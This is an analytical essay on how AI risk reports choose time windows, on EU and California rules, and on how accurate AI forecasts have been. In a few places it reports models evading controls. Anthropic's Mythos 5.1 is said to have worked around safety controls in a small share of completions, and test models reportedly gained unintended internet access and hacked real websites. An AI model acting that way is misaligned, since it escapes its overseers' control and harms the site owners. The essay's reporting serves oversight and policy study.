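Lawyers generally use "foreseeable" for what a reasonable person in the company's position could anticipate, which does not depend on how soon the harm would come. A slow harm that researchers have described in detail may be foreseeable twenty years ahead. The word can therefore cover distant risks that a three-year window would exclude. But it also allows the old argument about realism, since a company that regards loss of control as science fiction can say that no reasonable person would foresee it.

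The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to its safety chapter to assess four named risks, including loss of control. They therefore can't leave out loss of control by calling it unrealistic. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

For each risk they sort into tiers, usually by what a model can do, signatories must also estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and joint forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. These estimates supply the arrival date that a short-window assessment leaves out, but not the chance of catastrophe afterwards.

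Signatories must also describe, for each model, the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting its risks would no longer hold. Readers would then know when to stop relying on a "low" rating.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has no comparable forecasting duty. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does certain things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's or user's control.

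Fifty casualties is a far lower threshold than the 1,000 deaths the Lords committee used, so the law covers many disasters that would not be existential. Because the definition requires a "single incident", it might not cover people gradually handing over so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer take them back. The definition also concerns what one developer's model contributes, which makes it easier to hold a company responsible but harder to account for dangers that many companies create together.

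According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the company has a single compliance framework for both sets of rules. Under SB 53, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company can therefore face legal consequences for publishing a "low" rating, unlike a panel that considered superhuman robots "probably" impossible.

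### The case for assessing one model at a time

People can test a model that exists now, but nobody can produce comparable results for a model of 2034. METR found Mythos 5.2 substantially stronger than its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company and caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. Other researchers can dispute how to interpret such results.

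The assessment also concerns a decision the company must make before releasing a model. The company can delay the release, restrict the model or add safeguards, and it is clearly responsible if it goes ahead. No single company can make that kind of decision about global risk over a decade.

Frequent renewal lets the company correct its mistakes, which would take much longer to discover in a forecast for 2040. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" after learning of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz reports that its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during testing and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. In September it explained that the higher rating reflected increased uncertainty.

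The episode also shows that a company can misjudge its current models, so outside checks matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but reviewers who see only a company's own account can't easily discover what the company has missed.

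Even so, Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of periodic risk reports. Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose.

### The case against

Anthropic's risk ratings for individual models may each have been correct, but none shows where the series is heading or how much risk it adds up to. In April 2026 Anthropic called the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It again chose "very low" for Mythos 5 in June, after correcting a summary that had said "low" (Anthropic, 2026). That month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rated the risk from Sonnet 5 "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. After August, Anthropic rated the risk "low" for Mythos 5.1 and then for Mythos 5.2.

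In the invented example, each of ten annual assessments would show a risk only 50% higher than the one before, and none would include the 11% figure. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's biological weapons tests, in which scores rise slightly with each model but stay below the threshold. He expects people to notice one day that a large change has occurred, and doubts that this method will "catch that day in advance".

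Comparing each model with the last one is an efficient way to assess similar models, but it adds another weakness, because any mistake in the earlier rating carries over to the new one. For Opus 5 in July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) relied partly on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk the company had already rated "very low".

Some dangers may not come from any single model. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, as AI replaces human labour and judgement, without any system seizing power. If they are right, a company could truthfully keep rating every model as low-risk until that happened. Reviewing several companies at once would help a little. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined AI agents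 used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it too covered only the present, over a four-week window.

Assessing risks at release can also leave too little time to build protections that take years. Anthropic seemed aware of this in April, when it wrote that it would need to make faster progress on reducing risks "if we are to keep risks low", a warning that its risk rating did not include.

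Mowshowitz would like the risk reports to include projections for future models and what companies need to do about them, though he accepts that a 186-page document can't cover everything. A company could publish its rating with a separate estimate of how long it expects the rating to last. Keeping the two apart would address the possible objection that mixing test results with guesses makes the whole document less reliable. Signatories of the EU's Code already have to prepare much of that estimate and give it to the EU's AI Office. But they have to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may see the rating without the forecast.

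## How accurate forecasts are at different horizons, and how the reports' own claims fared

Anyone who states how long a risk rating will last has to forecast AI progress, and many officials doubt that people can forecast it far ahead. The British government gave that doubt as its reason for keeping a two-year window for malicious threats. If long forecasts are guesswork, a short window leaves out little useful information.

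This argument assumes that forecasts become much less accurate the further ahead they look, and that forecasts about the next few years of AI are good. The evidence for the first assumption is mixed, and there is fairly strong evidence against the second, at least for forecasts of what AI systems can do.

### Does accuracy fall with distance?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts for two decades, and people often cite his work to show that forecasts fail after a few years. In a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, he wrote that the experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, checked Tetlock's earlier results and found a smaller decline than that claim had led him to expect. Muehlhauser also notes that in a later tournament of mostly short-term questions, ordinary forecasters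 did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

Muehlhauser studied long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust its own. He searched for past forecasting exercises that looked at least ten years ahead and commissioned a new study of them, but could learn little from either. Many forecasts were too vague to check. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is true or false depending on whether a chess program counts. Forecasters had rarely given their confidence, so nobody could tell whether being right half the time was a good result. There was also seldom a simple rule, such as "the trend continues", to compare the forecasts with. His review therefore doesn't show that long forecasts fail, because people have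 mostly made them in a form that nobody could test.

The best direct test came four years later in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 and could not fully check until 2022. The participants, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997, were either specialists in the subject or well-informed generalists. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away.

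The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
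| Nuclear weapons, always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Errors more than doubled between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts in every group of forecasters. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because more things change in 25 years than in five, and the rule of predicting no change also became less accurate. The nuclear specialists improved on that rule most at long range. They only matched it over five years, but their error score was less than half as large over 25 years. They gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that acquired the bomb within 25 years, and 9% to the candidates that didn't.

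Another measure captures only how well forecasters tell likely cases from unlikely ones. It is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to three commentators, Tetlock and colleagues report that the nuclear specialists' score fell only from 0.98 for five-year forecasts to 0.97 for 25-year forecasts, while the generalists' score fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and specialists had no advantage.

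Forecasts become less accurate at longer horizons, but the rate of decline depends heavily on the subject. Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that nuclear proliferation is easier to forecast than border changes because its causes are regular. A state needs certain technology and motives, and experts know what to look for, whereas borders change for many unrelated local reasons.

This gives little reason for confidence in long-range forecasts about AI. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The samples were small, and participants spent about a minute on each country. Nuclear specialists in 1988 could also study four decades of states that had built the bomb or given up, whereas nobody has a comparable set of cases for AI systems that surpass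 people. The study refutes the general claim that nobody can forecast more than five years ahead, but a panel forecasting loss of control in 2045 would need some other reason to trust its numbers.

### Short forecasts about AI

Forecasters have misjudged AI progress even over a few years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts that forecasters in 2021 expected the best AI system to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best system scored far higher.

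The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test from June to October 2022, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity, with rewards for accuracy, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to AI developments that later occurred.

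| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The same people were too optimistic about climate, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the error. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

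Better language models raised all four AI results, so the results are not four independent forecasting failures. They still show that three years was long enough for AI progress to exceed experienced forecasters' predictions.

Newer results are more varied. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts that 421 people made for 2025 in a survey taken at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. The median forecast was nearly exact on two of five benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. It was somewhat too high on a test of software repair and too low on the other two, by 20 points on a cybersecurity test. Forecasters did worse on revenue and public opinion. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4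 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, about three times the real share.

The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. This expectation may have helped them forecast benchmarks in a year of fast progress, but within the survey, those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

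Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of several hundred experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question was about METR's measure of the longest software tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase that experts had expected by the end of the year came in under three weeks.

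The largest miss was in mathematics, where AI researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites the survey and reports that AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians checked it with several programs within a day.

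Todd concludes that nearly everyone expected slower AI progress over the previous 18 months than actually occurred, except for the heads of AI companies, who expected slightly faster progress. This conclusion supports his own argument from March 2025 that very capable AI might arrive by 2030, though he also lists his own mistakes, nearly all in the same direction. He adds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and national income so far.

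Some prominent forecasts did predict faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, has AI automating its own development during 2027. After the first year, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

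The usual argument for short windows therefore needs revising. A three-year limit doesn't ensure accuracy about AI capabilities, because forecasters have made large errors within three years. Twenty-year forecasts are probably even less accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that changing the wording of a question changes experts' answers substantially, and that experts disagree widely even when the question is the same. In one 2025 survey, a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The advantage of short forecasts is that people can test them sooner, as they did when they discovered the mistakes of 2022 by 2025 and could correct them.

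### How the official claims have done

As of December 2026, the forecast period of the Stanford panel's study of life in 2030 has four years left. The White House letter's twenty-year period has ten years left, and the Lords committee's three-year period has about two months left.

| Claim | Period | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford panel: driverless transport will be common | "Soon" | Failed, but could still come true by 2030 |
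| Stanford panel: home robots will keep to narrow jobs | To 2030 | Held so far |
| Stanford panel: no sudden, unexpected jumps in AI | To 2030 | Failed on "unexpected" |
| Stanford panel: superhuman robots probably impossible | None | Cannot be scored |
| White House: general AI at least decades away | To 2036 or later | Too early |
| Lords: near-term harms minor to moderate | To February 2027 | Held on deaths, unclear on cost |
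| Lords: no agreed warning signs of catastrophic AI | Early 2024 | Held |
| Lords: catastrophe not likely | To February 2027 | No catastrophe so far |
| Lords: existential catastrophe almost certain not to occur | To February 2027 | None so far |
| Lords: the same, "highly likely" | To 2034 | Too early |
| Lords: concerns "exaggerated" | None | Cannot be scored |

In 2016 the Stanford panel wrote that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace". In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median expert on the institute's panel expected 7.3% in 2027. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster of the title, expected only 2.2%, because companies have to build the cars and win permission city by city. If the share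 then keeps doubling every year, as he assumed, it will reach about 17% in 2030. Driverless cars would then be a familiar sight in many cities, so the Stanford panel may turn out to be right about 2030, its target year, even though "soon" was wrong.

It was rightly more cautious about home robots, expecting cost and mechanical limits to confine them to narrow jobs such as cleaning and delivery. Most home robots are still vacuum cleaners and other single-purpose machines.

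The panel did worst on software. It described AI as separate systems, each built for one kind of task, which was fair in 2016. A reader planning for 2030 would have expected that description to stay roughly true, but it didn't last half that long. By the early 2020s one language model could write essays, translate and program. In 2026 Claude models both repaired software and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. They still can't do everything a person can, and the panel's example of a machine that both drives and folds laundry is still hard to build.

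The panel also expected new techniques to arrive without "sudden, unexpected jumps". The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament shows that the progress was unexpected, but it is less clear whether it was sudden. Todd thinks AI stayed on a faster trend that began in 2024, while forecasters, including him, had assumed it would partly fall back to the old one. If he is right, steady progress surprised forecasters because they had misjudged its rate.

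The White House report's "decades" can't be scored after only one decade, but one can ask whether informed people would still write it. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert sees a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Multiplying gives roughly 20% by 2039, and somewhat less by 2036, when the letter's twenty years end. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. "Very unlikely" is a bit strong for a chance of that size, though not absurd. What the same experts forecast for the end of 2026 had almost happened before they finished answering, so their later dates may be too late as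 well.

The Lords committee's forecast of near-term harms has an upper limit of 200 deaths on the risk register's scale, and no publicly known attack in Britain that involved a language model has killed close to that many people. The financial limit is much harder to check because hackers can do billions of pounds of damage, and investigators would have to work out how much of it the hackers could not have done without AI. The committee gave no method for doing this.

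The committee's warning about leaps in capability has proved more accurate than its reassurance. It thought people lacked warning signs for the gravest AI risks, and admitted that new models might change its view of catastrophe. Both points look right. In 2025 OpenAI raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. The median respondent in Epoch AI's survey had given this change a 30% chance. A model could reach "high" by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training in a relevant field, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 seems to have done so. In 2024 the committee had written that an attacker would still need some expertise. An attacker would also still need materials and somewhere to work, so such help removes one of several obstacles.

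No AI catastrophe of the kind the committee defined, with more than 1,000 deaths in Britain, has occurred. If none occurs by February, the committee's statement that one was "not likely" will have passed the only test available, as will the stronger forecast about existential risk. Both tests were easy to pass. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, for example, would also have called it not likely.

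### What a quiet period can and cannot show

Three years without a catastrophe are only very slight evidence for a lower estimate of the risk. Suppose one assessor had put the chance of catastrophe over the three years at 1% and another at 20%, and a reader in 2024 thought each equally likely to be right. The first assessor gave a 99% chance of no catastrophe and the second gave 80%, so the reader should now favour the first by about 55 to 45.

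Tetlock and colleagues face the same difficulty with nuclear war. In 1997, their proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 11% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the generalists gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists earned better scores. If a nuclear war had broken out between 2007 and 2022, the generalists would have scored better. Tetlock and colleagues write that they can never know whether the true risk was 5% a year and the world was lucky, or whether it was a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war is 0.95^25, or about 28%.

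The inference is even weaker for AI, because many of the feared scenarios require systems that nobody has built yet. Even the most worried people thought the chance of such a catastrophe in 2025 was close to zero, so its absence does little to show which side is right.

People who worry about AI can make the opposite mistake and treat each failed forecast about capabilities as proof that disaster is likely. Fast progress directly raises the chance that a dangerous capability arrives, but not the chance that catastrophe follows. In the earlier invented example, the chance of catastrophe after arrival is 10%, so doubling the chance of arrival within ten years from 40% to 80% doubles the risk from 4% to 8%. The risk can't exceed 10% unless catastrophe after arrival also becomes more likely. Faster progress might make it more likely by leaving less time for safety work, but that claim needs its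 own argument and evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from its 2022 tournament and their estimates of any long-term risk. Participants who anticipated AI's benchmark results were not consistently more or less afraid. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress most, but the finding does not support discounting their views on extinction for that reason. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

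### Alternatives to a single window

Asking about several horizons lets a reader see a risk rising, which a single figure can't show. The World Economic Forum already asks about two years and ten, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel often gives three dates. For whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, it asked about 2027, 2030 and 2040. The main drawback is that people are not very good at keeping their answers consistent. A 20% chance over five years, at a constant rate, implies 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most participants who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later estimates by too little, as if anchored to their first answer. Their long-horizon figures would be too low even if the short one were right. Officials could reduce the problem by showing people what their first answer implies before they give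 the next.

A panel can forecast what will happen if AI systems gain a particular capability, rather than what will happen by a date such as 2030. In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for findings of this kind that would most change the minds of worried and sceptical participants. This approach separates disputes about when a capability will arrive from disputes about how dangerous it would be, and a forecast stays useful if the capability arrives ten years early.

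It is hard to decide when the condition has been met. Under the institute's question about Millennium problems, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Computers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but it can't count before late 2028. That delay is sensible for a prize, but a safety measure that waited for the same kind of confirmation would begin at least two years after the capability it was meant for.

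The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes four paths to 2030, from levelling off to dramatic acceleration, and does not say how likely each one is. This lets people with very different expectations plan together without having to invent a number. But a set of scenarios that covers everything can't be wrong, and it gives a minister no reason to prepare for one path before another. A single detailed story such as *AI 2027*, by contrast, is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and readers tend to treat it as a prediction of every detail. *AI 2027* partly made up for this by including figures that could be graded. Its forecasters calculated that at 65% of the predicted speed, the sequence they had set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, although they expected limits on computing power and staff to slow it further.

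METR's measure of task length is probably the best-known indicator of progress in AI agents. Officials could follow it for early warning, much as the White House's 2016 plan had them watch for milestones.

It may give them little notice, since it roughly doubled in the 18 days between two readings. Any measure also has an upper limit. Todd reports that AI scored 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, leaving the test little room to measure further progress. Epoch AI adds that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, so a high score may not mean that AI can do the corresponding job.

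An organisation that defines an indicator can drop it before a forecast is resolved. Epoch AI's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for the danger of AI persuasion from medium to high during 2025, and the median forecast was a 40% chance. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, so the question was never resolved.
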